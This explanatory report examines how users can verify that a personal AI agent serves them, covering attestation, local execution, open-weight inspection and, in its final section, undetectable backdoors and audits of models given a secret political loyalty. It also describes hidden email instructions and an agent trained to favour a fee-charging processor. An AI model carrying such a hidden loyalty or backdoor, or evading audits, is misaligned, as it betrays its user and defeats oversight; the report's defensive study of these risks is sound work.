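# Technical assurances that a personal AI agent answers to its user rather than its provider

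## What the user needs to check, and the tools for checking it

A personal AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks for one person. It reads the person's messages, stores information about their affairs and acts in their name. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text and waits for the next question, an agent receives a goal and chooses the steps. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) report in *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford University, that Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and several other companies have put agents into browsers and apps since early 2025.

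The provider, the company that supplies the agent, may train the model, host it, write the software around it, or do all three, and it can usually change what it supplies at any time. Technical assurances let the user, or an expert working for the user, check facts about the agent without taking the provider's word for them. Some users run the model on their own machine. Others rely on open weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, when anyone may download them), on hardware that hides data from the machine's owner and reports which software it runs, or on encryption keys that never leave their own devices. These methods can give good evidence of which software ran and who could read the data, but it is much harder to prove whose interests the agent serves.

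### The parts of an agent and who controls them

Take an agent that reads its user's mail, keeps a memory and pays bills. When the electricity company emails an invoice, the agent recognises it, compares the amount with earlier ones and sends the payment. In an ordinary hosted service, control over its parts looks roughly like this:

| Part | Role in the example | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Turn the text of an email into a decision about what to do | The company that trained the model |
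| System prompt | Text placed before the user's message that tells the model how to behave | The company that built the agent; the model's developer may add text of its own |
| Serving software | Loads the weights, assembles the prompt, passes the model's requests to the tools | The hosting company, on machines that a cloud operator may own |
| Tools | Fetch mail, send payments | The agent's builder writes the connectors; the mail service and the bank run the other end |
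| Stored memory | Past bills, account numbers, habits, names | The hosting company |
| Keys | Open the mailbox, authorise payments, decrypt the memory | The user grants access; the hosting company holds the keys |
| Update channel | Brings new weights, prompts and code into service | The hosting company and the model's developer |

The user controls little beyond their own messages and the decision to grant or withdraw access. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) found control similarly divided in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, a design for securing hosted agents, and noted that an agent's components rarely belong to one party. *AI Agents are not ready* argues that this division creates a legal problem. The law of agency pairs one principal with one agent, but trainers, hosts, developers, tool providers and users all shape what an AI agent does, so there is no single relationship to which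 a duty of loyalty can apply.

### What it means to answer to the user

An agent answers to its user when it follows the user's instructions within public limits and no undisclosed party directs it. A company can direct an agent by writing an instruction into the system prompt or by training the model to behave as if the instruction were there.

Answering to the user is different from privacy. An agent could keep every email secret and still steer payments toward a company its user has never heard of, or it could do exactly what its user asks while the provider's engineers read the logs. It is also different from general safety. An agent that deletes the wrong folder by mistake is unsafe, even though nobody else directed it to, and an agent that helps its user defraud a neighbour may still be answering to that user.

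An agent can also meet the definition without being loyal in the legal sense. *AI loyalty* (2020) called systems loyal to the degree that their design minimises and discloses conflicts of interest and puts users' interests first. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) applies a similar duty to developers, who should not let their interest in engagement, retention or revenue drive design at users' expense. If a provider announces at sign-up that its agent always pays through a partner that charges a fee, the agent could still answer to its user, because the limit is public. Genasci Smith and colleagues would reply that disclosure helps only people who have time to read it and an alternative to switch to, and that the user never sees the options the agent passed over. This is a persuasive argument about what the law should require, but "best interests" gives someone trying to verify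 an agent no fixed text to compare its behaviour with. It can also conflict with the user's instructions. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), an agent with fiduciary duties may decline a request when declining is better for the user.

Users also cannot count on their contracts to require loyalty. Loyal Agents' *Observable Contractual Loyalty* (2026), a framework for testing agents against agreed duties, surveyed the consumer terms of leading AI products and found none that expressly accepts a duty of loyalty.

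Providers do publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sorts instructions into levels of authority. The highest are root rules, which nobody can override in a conversation. Next are OpenAI's system-level instructions, then those of developers (companies that build products on the model), then those of users, and finally guidelines that context alone can override. OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Zvi Mowshowitz found in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the order of authority stayed fundamentally the same.

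Ranking the user below the provider does not by itself breach the definition, because the user can read the published ranking before handing over a bank login, and a tester can compare the agent's conduct with it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* makes a similar distinction: governance, market pressure and public scrutiny can act on a loyalty that a company documents, but a secret loyalty, which someone puts into a model without disclosing it, needs technical defences.

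Published rules still leave gaps. OpenAI acknowledges that the public version of its Model Spec may omit details. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, the equivalent document for the Claude models, mentions narrower guidelines that the company may use in training without publishing them widely. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that the Spec covers the model but not other parts of the product, such as memory and monitoring, and that OpenAI's models do not yet fully follow it.

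Public rules leave a larger gap when they permit private instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic both let businesses give the model instructions that the user may not see. In one of OpenAI's worked examples, a shop's assistant follows the shop's instruction to steer a customer away from competitors' products. Most customers would expect this from a shop's own assistant, but in a personal agent the same hidden instruction would direct how the user's money is spent. A general notice that developers may give instructions does not disclose that particular one. Anthropic lets businesses restrict what Claude does for users but not turn it against users' basic interests. A user would want to check, among other things, whether a given prompt stays within that limit.

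### Three threats

A silent update is a change to the model, its instructions or its software that the user neither agreed to nor heard about. In the example, the hosting company replaces the model with a cheaper one. The company intends no harm, and the app looks the same. But unlike the old model, the new one doesn't ask the user before paying a bill that has doubled since the previous month.

A covert instruction is one that someone other than the user gives the agent and that the user cannot see. The agent's builder might add a line to the system prompt telling it to pay through a certain processor unless the user names another method, and not to mention free bank transfers. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a similar case, a shopping agent whose system prompt favours certain sellers even when a lower price is available, and argues that such an agent works partly for the company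 that deployed it. Training can produce the same preference, and then there is no written instruction to find. Outsiders can also give covert instructions, for instance by hiding text in an email that the agent reads.

In compelled access, a court or government orders a company to hand over data or alter software. It might order the hosting company to hand over the agent's memory, which holds years of records about the user's bills and correspondents. It might go further and make the company add code that copies each incoming email to an investigator. That code would arrive through the update channel, so the user would experience it as a silent update.

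### The tools

A cryptographic hash function takes a file of any size and returns a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the common function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Finding two files with the same SHA-256 hash by brute force would take about $2^{128}$ attempts, far more than any computer could make. Two people can therefore confirm that they have identical copies of a model's weights, even hundreds of gigabytes of them, by comparing hashes, but they can't learn from the hashes how the model behaves.

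Public-key cryptography uses pairs of keys, one that the owner keeps secret and one that the owner publishes. With public-key encryption, anyone can use the public key to scramble a message so that only the holder of the secret key can read it. With a digital signature, the owner uses the secret key to compute a signature on a message, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the owner signed it and that nobody has altered it since. A valid signature on an update shows who released it, but is not evidence that the update is good for the user.

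Encryption protects the agent's memory on a disk and the user's mail crossing a network, but the model has to work on readable text, which whoever runs the machine can also read. Methods exist for computing directly on encrypted data, but Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) estimate in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, a survey of hardware protection for agents, that using them takes a hundred to ten thousand times as much computation. They judge that impractical for large interactive models, and this is the main reason for turning to special hardware.

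A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor designed to keep even the machine's operator from reading or altering its memory. Running programs inside TEEs is called confidential computing. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, the hardware encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it. The protection has to cover every chip that handles the data. Large models run on graphics processors, and a TEE in the main processor alone leaves the graphics processor's memory exposed.

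A measurement is a hash of the software that someone loads into a TEE. Many designs build it up one component at a time. If $c_i$ is the $i$-th component and $H$ the hash function, then

$$m_i = H(m_{i-1} \,\|\, H(c_i)),$$

where $\|$ means joining two strings end to end. The final value depends on every component and on their order, so swapping one program for another changes it.

Remote attestation sends that value to someone far away. The hardware signs the measurement with a key that the chip's maker vouches for, and the user's device checks the signature before it sends any mail. The check works only if the maker is honest and the chip is sound. Engineers use the term "root of trust" for a component that must be trustworthy for the other checks to work.

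A transparency log is a public record that its operator can add entries to, but nobody can remove or change an entry without being detected. The operator hashes all the entries together into one short value that depends on every entry. Anyone who kept last month's value can demand proof that this month's log still contains everything the old one did. If users' devices connect only to software whose measurement is in the log, a provider can still release a harmful version, but the release will leave a permanent trace there.

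### Four claims that people confuse

Marketing for secure AI services tends to run together four statements:

- Nobody else can read the data.
- This exact software ran.
- The software is unchanged since someone inspected it.
- The software serves the user.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can stop the operator from looking into memory, but a program inside the TEE can still send the provider a copy of every email. To show that nobody else can read the data, someone therefore has to examine the program as well as the hardware.

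Attestation is evidence that this exact software ran, but only for the parts that were measured. If the serving software fetches its system prompt from a database after starting up, the measurement is the same whatever the prompt contains. Bodea and colleagues deal with this by also measuring models, adapters (small add-ons that adjust a model's behaviour) and prompts, and binding them all into the agent's attested identity. Even a complete measurement is only a string of characters (a hash) until someone connects it to software that a person has examined. To show that nothing has changed since the inspection, someone must record the hash of the software the inspector examined and compare it with the hash of the software running now.

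Suppose the bill-paying agent has all of these protections. It runs in a TEE that covers both the CPU and the GPU. An auditor has read the code, confirmed that it sends data only to the user's mail service and to whichever payment service handles a bill, and published the hashes of the code, the system prompt and the weights. The user's device checks the attestation every morning, and the hashes match. But before the audit, the company that trained the model taught it to favour one payment processor whenever a bill is nearly due. When an $80 electricity bill is nearly due, the agent pays it through that processor for a $2.40 fee, although a bank transfer would have been free. No outsider has read the mail beyond what the payment required, and the agent is running exactly the software the auditor approved, yet it has served someone else's interests over the user's. Reading the code does not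 reveal the preference, because it lies in the weights, and the daily attestation confirms only that the same biased model is still running.

The engineers who build these systems acknowledge this limit. Bodea and colleagues assume that a component, once validated, behaves according to its measurement, and Forough and colleagues call their security goals intentionally narrower than full agent safety. Conversely, a conscientious company with ordinary servers and no attestation may run an agent that does only what its user wants, but the user has no way to tell.

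Restricting what the agent can do offers some protection even when its aims are unknown. In the system that Bodea and colleagues built, the user submits a policy with each task, software outside the agent checks every action against the policy, and a tamper-evident log records what happened. A rule that allows payments only by bank transfer would have saved the 2.40. A policy would not stop an agent from leaving a cheaper electricity tariff out of its summary of the morning's mail, because the user would have to know about the omission before writing a rule against it.

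## Running the model on the user's own device

A user can remove the hosting company by running the model on their own machine. The user then holds the weights, system prompt, serving software, stored memory and keys, and decides when any of them changes. Other parties control only the services that the agent's tools connect to, such as the mail service and the bank. To set this up, the user first chooses a model that fits the machine, then downloads it, records its hash, runs it with open-source software, turns off automatic updates, blocks network access except to named tools, and finally watches the traffic to confirm that the block works.

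### Choosing a model that fits

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in fast memory, either on a graphics card or in a machine such as a Mac, whose processors share one pool. The weights take

$$\text{bytes for weights} = \frac{\text{parameters} \times \text{bits per weight}}{8},$$

where the parameters are the individual numbers in the weights. Developers usually publish 16 bits for each. Quantisation rounds them to fewer bits, often about four, which shrinks the file and costs some accuracy.

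The model also needs room for the text it is working on. For each token (a word or a piece of one) it stores a "key" and a "value", lists of numbers that its attention layers consult when they process later tokens. This attention cache takes

$$\text{bytes for cache} = 2 \times L \times h \times d \times b \times T,$$

where $L$ is the number of layers that use full attention, $h$ the number of key-value heads (parallel sets of keys and values) in each layer, $d$ the size of a head, $b$ the bytes per stored number and $T$ the number of tokens.

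Take Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba released in August 2026. It shares the top of its size class with Nanbeige4.3-33B in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*. The model card from Qwen, the Alibaba team that built it, lists 27 billion parameters, 64 layers, 4 key-value heads, a head size of 256 and a context (the most text the model can take in at once) of 262,144 tokens. Only 16 of the 64 layers use full attention. The other 48 keep a summary that stays the same size however long the text grows, so $L$ is 16. Someone who put in 64 would overestimate the cache fourfold and might rule out a machine that can run the model. At two bytes per number, the cache takes

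$$2 \times 16 \times 4 \times 256 \times 2 = 65{,}536 \text{ bytes per token},$$

or 17.2 GB for the full context.

The first formula gives 13.5 GB for four-bit weights, but the actual files are around 17 GB, according to Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond*. That is about five bits per weight, because four-bit formats also store scaling factors and keep some weights at higher precision.

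| Weights | Context | Bytes per cached number | Weights + cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 54 GB | 262,144 tokens | 2 | 71.2 GB |
| Four-bit file, 17 GB | 262,144 tokens | 2 | 34.2 GB |
| Four-bit file, 17 GB | 262,144 tokens | 1 | 25.6 GB |
| Four-bit file, 17 GB | 112,000 tokens | 1 | 20.7 GB |

The last row matches a test by Tom's Hardware, which fit a context of about 112,000 tokens with a one-byte cache on 24 GB graphics cards before running out of memory. Working space took up the few gigabytes missing from the sum, and a buyer should allow for them.

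A model that fits in memory can still be slow. On a 32 GB RTX 5090, one of the fastest consumer cards, the testers got the full context to load in the popular program llama.cpp, but at long contexts the first word of the answer took roughly half an hour to appear. They suspected a software fault, since an older RTX 3090 did not have the problem. Two RTX 5090s running different software produced 100 to 110 tokens per second, in a computer that would cost over $13,000. *Silicon Showdown* (2026), an academic study of consumer hardware, also found that the RTX 5090 took more than 2.2 times as long as its predecessor to start answering, and suggested immature software as a possible cause. Anyone buying a machine for an agent should therefore look for tests with long inputs, since the agent may have to read a whole mailbox.

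Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which makes them faster but saves no memory. Local Model Watch's *Qwen4-35B-A3BマルチモーダルMoEモデル公開、GGUFやvLLMに対応* (2026) reports the December release of Qwen4-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion for each token. All 35 billion must still fit in memory, which takes 17.5 GB at four bits per parameter.

### Installing the model and closing it off

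The safest place to download the weights is the developer's own repository. A format that stores numbers and settings, such as safetensors or GGUF, is safer than some older formats, which can run code as they load. Quantised files often come from a third party. Tom's Hardware, for instance, used a version from a company called Unsloth. A user who downloads such a file relies on whoever converted it as well as on the original developer. The user can avoid this by converting the 54 GB original at home. A GGUF file may also contain a template that arranges the prompt. The user should read this template because it can insert text of its own.

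Next, the user computes the SHA-256 hash of each file, compares it with the hash that the publisher lists, and records it somewhere the computer cannot alter, such as on paper. If the hash is the same next month, the weights have not changed, and any hidden aims trained into them are still there.

To run the model, the user needs a program that loads the weights and answers requests. *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026* (2026), one developer's tests on a MacBook, used llama.cpp, which is open source. A single command starts a server at 127.0.0.1, an address that only programs on the same computer can reach. The command can also download a model the first time it runs. Once the user has recorded a hash, it is better to start the server from the file on disk, so that it is clear which copy was loaded.

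The agent is a second program, which sends prompts to the model and carries out the actions the model requests. Migdał (2026), in *Qwen 3.6 27B is the sweet spot for local development*, paired llama.cpp with the coding agent OpenCode on a laptop. Agents usually reach a local model through the same interface that hosted services use, so one setting, the server's address, determines whether the user's mail goes to another program on the same computer or to a company.

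Automatic updates can undo this work. Local Model Watch's *Qwen 3.8-27Bは実用十分か？* (2026) links to news that a November release of Ollama, another popular program for running local models, added automatic upgrades of models for llama.cpp. A user who has recorded a hash would want to approve any upgrade first, including upgrades to the agent and its connectors. A program that reads mail from strangers still needs security fixes after automatic updates are turned off, but the user chooses when to install them and then records the new hashes.

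Running the model server and the agent's tools as separate programs with separate permissions helps with the network block. The model server needs no internet access. The bill-paying agent's tools need to reach only the mail server and the bank, so a firewall can block every other destination.

If the model can summarise a stored bill with the network unplugged, it is running on the computer. The user can then reconnect, let the agent handle a bill and list every address the computer contacts. Recording these addresses on the router or a second machine is better, because a tampered-with operating system could omit connections from its own records. Encryption hides the contents of messages but not their destinations or the amount of data. An hour without traffic proves little by itself, since a program could wait a week before sending anything. The firewall protects the user, and watching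 the traffic shows that the firewall works.

### What a local model can and cannot do

Users who want this control have to accept a weaker model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (August 2025) that models running on a single top gaming graphics card matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch cautioned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks.

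In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged by four months, or 8 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. That estimate covers open models of any size, and the largest need far more memory than a home computer has. The lag also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, put open models 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. The private figure is the better guide for a personal agent, because developers have not tuned their models on the user's email either.

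A forum comment relayed by Local Model Watch gives a more recent comparison for consumer hardware. It puts Qwen3.8-27B, from August 2026, at 153 on the Epoch index and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, at 152. That would be a lag of just under nine months, within Epoch's earlier range. The one-point lead means little, because Epoch's own table in May put Opus 4.5 at about 150, with an uncertainty range of 147 to 157.

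Qwen compared Qwen3.8-27B with Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model from February 2026. Qwen3.8-27B scored higher at operating a computer through its screen (84.3 against 72.7 on the benchmark OSWorld-Verified), but lower at tasks in a command-line terminal (73.0 against 78.2) and on HLE, a benchmark of expert questions (30.8 against 40.0). These are Qwen's own tests, and newer hosted models have come out since. Anthropic released a successor to Opus 4.6 in April, and in November Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second overall.

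Most home users will also run a quantised copy. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) estimates that four-bit versions typically lose 1 to 3 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The best model for a 128 GB MacBook rose from 10 to 47 on that index between May 2024 and May 2026. The laptop's maximum memory did not change in that time, and better models produced nearly all the gain. A machine bought today should therefore become more useful as new weights are released.

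For short requests, local models are already good enough most of the time. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) tested more than 20 of them on a sample of a million real chat and reasoning queries, each with a single question and answer, and found that they could handle 88.7%. Local models fall further short on harder work, where the hardware also matters more. In *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026), models had to extract diagrams of cause and effect from text. The best local result, 77%, equalled that of mid-tier cloud models but required a Mac with at least 192 GB of memory. The study projected 40 to 50% for a 16 GB laptop.

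A less accurate model hurts an agent most on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake will finish a 50-step task only 36% of the time ($0.98^{50}$), while one that is right 99.5% of the time will finish it 78% of the time. Real agents do recover from some errors, but tests show the same pattern. In the MacBook tests, the smallest version of Google's Gemma 4 passed all 14 checks of single tool calls, but only 3 of 6 tasks that required a loop of actions. With a reasoning mode on, it passed 5 of those 6. The much larger Qwen3.8-27B succeeded on the first attempt 20.4% of the time on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult agent tasks, up from 10.6% for the version two releases earlier.

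*Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool* (Ellis, 2026) describes running earlier Qwen models in a small software business. The graphics card paid for itself within two or three months, but the models could not work unsupervised because they fell into endless loops and made things up, especially when quantised to fit a consumer card. Users in the discussion that Local Model Watch covered reported similar loops with Qwen3.8-27B. These failures suggest letting the bill-paying agent's local model read invoices and prepare payments, with the user approving each one, rather than leaving it to clear a month of bills overnight.

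### Local execution against the three threats

With automatic updates off and the network closed, the company that trained the model cannot change the copy on the user's disk, and the recorded hash would expose a change by anyone else. Local execution is therefore strong protection against silent updates to the model. It is weaker protection against the maker of the operating system, who can still push an update. The operating system controls every program on the machine, including the one that computes the hash. Refusing its updates for long leaves known security holes open, so most users will keep trusting Microsoft, Apple or a Linux distributor.

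Covert instructions in text become much easier to find, because the user writes the system prompt and can log everything that enters the model. But an email with hidden instructions will still reach the agent, and the downloaded model will still have any preference trained into its weights.

Running the model locally helps against compelled access mainly because no hosting company holds the agent's memory, so an order to the model's developer would produce nothing about this user. But police can seize and search the computer in the user's home, and the bank and the mail service keep their own copies of what passed through them. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026), a study of small models, notes that local execution alone does not guarantee privacy, because logs, disk security and telemetry (usage data that software sends to its maker) still matter. Whoever takes the machine also gets the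 log that helps the user find covert instructions. Full-disk encryption protects these records mainly while the computer is switched off.

Data can also leave the device through the agent's tools. A web search reveals what the agent is looking for, and a payment shows the bank whom the user owes. The firewall limits where the agent can send data, but not which data it sends. An agent that sends email needs the mail server on the permitted list, so it could email its entire memory to any address without contacting a forbidden machine. The mail connector therefore needs its own limits, such as read-only access to the mailbox, with the user confirming every outgoing message.

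### Assistants that move between device and cloud

Since small models handle most requests, a company can run one on the device and pass harder requests to a larger hosted model. Apple Intelligence worked this way at its launch in 2024. The software automatically routed each request to the on-device model or to Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers, but it asked the user before sending a question to ChatGPT. In the settings, users could export a report of the requests sent to Apple's servers.

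A report after the fact is useful to an auditor, but by then the data have left the device. The risk is greater for agents because they take many steps. If each step of a 20-step task had an 88.7% chance of staying on the device, as the single-question figure suggests, and the steps were independent, the whole task would stay there only 9% of the time. This is a rough guide, because steps within a task are not independent. A step sent to a hosted model may also include the mail and memory that the agent has gathered so far, so one hosted call can reveal data that the other nineteen steps kept on the device.

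The developer can instead decide in advance which kinds of call may leave the device. *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (2026) compared local and hosted models on each kind of call made by a working home-automation agent. One kind accounted for about 81% of the cost of using hosted models, because its prompt lists everything in the home that the agent can control. A mid-sized local model handled that call, so keeping it on the device would save most of the money and keep the list private. A fixed division is also easier to check than a router that judges each request as it arrives, because the user or an auditor can read which kinds of call may leave. The router's provider could also change its threshold in a silent update.

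An agent that advertises Qwen3.8-27B might run the model on the user's device or use the hosted version. Qwen announced the hosted version with a longer default context and built-in tools, and recommends it for easy integration. The firewall lets the user detect cloud use, because if the agent tries to pass a hard request to the cloud, the request fails and the user sees the error. A user who wants the stronger cloud model for some tasks can then allow only its address, preferably with software that first shows the exact text it is about to send.

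### When the device checks the model for its vendor

In the set-up so far, the owner records the hash and decides what to do if it changes. A device can also check its model on behalf of its vendor. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system for devices that come with a language model installed. Its stated purpose is to protect the vendor's intellectual property by letting only authorised models run.

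Before the sale, the vendor adjusts the weights slightly so that when each layer processes certain secret inputs, its output encodes a signature specific to the device. On the device, a timer inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) triggers a check at regular intervals, for example every 50 to 500 generated tokens. The system copies a random selection of layers into the TEE, runs the secret inputs through them and reads the signature from their outputs. If any bit doesn't match, the TEE raises an alarm and resets the device. Between checks, software beneath the operating system watches the memory that holds the model and stops the model if that memory changes.

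Checking only some of the layers keeps the cost down, and repetition makes up for it. If a model has $M$ layers, someone has altered $t$ of them, and each check samples $k$, the chance of escaping $r$ checks is

$$P = \left( \binom{M-t}{k} \Big/ \binom{M}{k} \right)^{r}.$$

If one layer of a 32-layer model has been altered and each check covers four layers, a check has an 87.5% chance (28/32) of missing the change. After 20 checks, which take 1,000 tokens at the shortest interval, the chance that the change is still undetected falls to about 7%. If every layer has been replaced, the first check detects it. Zhang and colleagues tested the design on models of 1 to 15 billion parameters and report that it recovered the complete signature from authorised models, with 62 times less delay than the best earlier method.

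The check is meant to stop a reseller from replacing the installed model with an inferior or illegal one, which benefits the buyer. But it cannot distinguish the reseller from the owner. Suppose the owner of the bill-paying agent finds that the installed model favours a certain payment processor, and either retrains it to remove the preference or replaces it with a model that an independent expert has examined. The device would treat either change as an attack and reset itself. The biased original would still pass the check, because the signature shows only that the vendor approved the weights.

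Before buying a device for a personal agent, the user should therefore find out whether they can switch off such a check or register their own model. If they can do neither, the vendor still chooses the model, even though it runs on the user's device.

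## Examining open weights for hidden aims

A user who runs an open-weight model can also investigate it. They can confirm that their copy is the one the developer published, keep it unchanged for years, test it as often as they like without the developer knowing, and retrain it. Users of a hosted model can do much less, because the provider can watch the tests, limit their number or replace the model between tests.

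### Confirming that a copy is the published one

Comparing hashes protects the user only if the published hash is genuine. Someone who breaks into a download page can replace both the weights and the hash beside them. A developer can guard against this by signing the hash, as long as the user gets the developer's public key from somewhere other than the download page.

This check doesn't work for quantised copies, because a four-bit file of Qwen3.8-27B has a different hash from the 16-bit original. Repackaging the same numbers in another file format also changes the hash, although software can still compare the numbers one by one. The user can compare a quantised copy's hash only with one provided by whoever made the copy. If that person names the program and settings, and the program gives the same output every time, someone else can repeat the conversion from the signed original and see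 whether the hashes match. Quantisation also changes the model's behaviour slightly, so testers should examine the file that the agent will load.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code in a model's files, which ordinary malware scanners look for, from hidden behaviour trained into the weights. A signed hash reveals changes made after release, but not what the developer, or someone who tampered with the developer's training data, did before then.

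### Why reading the weights is not enough

In an ordinary program, a rule that favours one payment processor would be a line of code that an auditor could find. In a language model, no single weight represents the rule. Billions of weights together determine each word of output, and the same weights are used in many unrelated tasks. Finding that the model can identify the processor by name does not show that it favours the processor, because any capable model can identify payment companies.

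The hidden behaviour that researchers have studied most is the backdoor, which stays inactive until a trigger appears in the input. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a model with a backdoor as one that follows two policies. For an input $x$, an output $y$ and a trigger phrase $T$,

$$p(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_t(y \mid x) & \text{if } x \text{ contains } T, \\ p_b(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

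where $p_b$ is the normal behaviour and $p_t$ the attacker's. A secret loyalty can be less regular than this. The model may react to a kind of situation, such as a bill that is nearly due, and may help the favoured party in a different way each time.

### What cryptography proves about undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that no efficient test can detect some backdoors. Their results concern classifiers that sort inputs into two classes, such as loan applications to approve ($+1$) or refuse ($-1$). An honest training procedure returns a classifier $h$. A dishonest one returns a classifier $\tilde{h}$ and a secret key, whose holder can reverse the classification of any input $x$ by changing it slightly into an input $x'$, so that $\tilde{h}(x') = -\tilde{h}(x)$. The backdoor is undetectable if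 no efficient (polynomial-time) test can distinguish $\tilde{h}$ from $h$ noticeably better than guessing.

For black-box inspection, in which the inspector sees only inputs and outputs, the theorem covers any classifier. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography needs the same assumption. The construction treats one part of the input, $m$, as a message and another part, $\sigma$, as a possible digital signature:

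$$\tilde{h}(m, \sigma) = \begin{cases} \text{the attacker's choice} & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } m, \\ h(m, \sigma) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An inspector who cannot forge signatures cannot find any input on which the two classifiers differ. Someone who reads the weights and notices the signature check still could not make an input that passes it, even after seeing earlier inputs that did.

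For white-box inspection, in which the inspector also has the weights and the training data, the theorem is much narrower. It covers networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random, such as

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sgn}\left( \sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big) \right).$$

An honest trainer draws the numbers $g_i$ and $b_i$ at random and learns only the $w_i$. The dishonest trainer uses the same procedure and data, but draws $g_i$ and $b_i$ from a distribution with a faint pattern that depends on the secret key. Adding the key to an input flips the sign of every cosine, and therefore the answer. Detecting the pattern would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are intractable. A similar construction for another kind of one-layer network relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a weak signal that affects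 only a few of many variables.

Since only the random numbers differ, a trainer could publish the data, prove that the training followed the agreed steps and still hide the backdoor. An inspector would also need proof that the random numbers were generated honestly.

Goldwasser and colleagues call this white-box construction a proof of concept, and it does not apply to ordinary language models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the proof needs weights from a known random distribution, which a pre-trained model does not have, and that it avoids the problem of carrying a planted signal through many layers. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa extended white-box undetectability to deeper networks, but only if the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input and the later layers roughly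 preserve distances. Language models normally learn their first layer. Bogdanov and colleagues note that another construction covers language models. It relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs that is still far from practical.

Another construction uses cryptographic functions to build a backdoor into a language model's weights. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), nobody without the key can efficiently trigger this backdoor, even with access to the weights, but the construction does not make it fully undetectable. So nobody has proved that inspecting an ordinary language model's weights must fail, but no amount of behavioural testing can rule out a backdoor of this kind. If the bill-paying agent had one, the holder of the key could trigger it by putting a valid signature, which no tester would guess, in an invoice's reference number.

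*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a defender can recover the rule for what triggers a backdoor if that rule entered the model only through the labels on its training examples, which mark whether each example shows the bad behaviour. Training of this kind learns the rule from examples, so a defender with the weights and equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn it just as accurately. A rule that is too hard to learn cannot enter the model through labels at all. In Kaneko's experiments on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

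This theorem does not contradict the earlier one, because the attacker in Goldwasser and colleagues' proofs tampers with random numbers or adds a signature check directly. The company that trains a model can do either, but an outsider who slips examples into its training data cannot. Kaneko's result is therefore more reassuring about outsiders than about the developer. It also assumes that the defender already has examples of triggering inputs, which an auditor who only suspects a backdoor does not have.

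### Audits of models with a known secret loyalty

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) created models with a secret loyalty to a particular politician to see whether auditors could find it. The models are versions of Qwen-2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. When a user expresses extreme views and acting on them would benefit the politician, the model encourages the user to act. Otherwise it behaves like a normal assistant. The models showed the loyalty in 70.0%, 69.5% and 70.0% of 200 triggering conversations each, and in at most 1% of similar conversations about other politicians.

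The static audits, which used prompts written in advance, applied five techniques. Auditors asked the model about its loyalties, wrote the start of a revealing answer for it to continue, did the same with a private scratchpad, had it continue raw text, or let it write the user's side of the conversation. Lamerton and Roger also varied how much the auditor knew:

| What the auditor knew | Loyalty detected, by technique and model size |
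|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The same, plus the situation that triggers this loyalty | 0% |
| The same, plus the favoured politician but not the situation | 0% to 17% |

Each percentage comes from only 30 replies, so a technique that worked 10% of the time would still have about a 4% chance of failing all 30 times. But at each of the first three levels, all five techniques failed every time on all three models, or 450 failures per level. If the average success rate were even 1%, and the replies were independent, the chance of 450 failures in a row would be only about 1%.

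Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations, could not reliably distinguish the loyal models from the originals either, until it was given both the politician's identity and the situation. It then drew out loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations. But the smallest original model, which had no such loyalty, gave loyal-looking replies in 70% of its conversations. Extreme prompts can produce extreme answers from any model, so even an audit that tests for the right loyalty needs a model without that loyalty for comparison.

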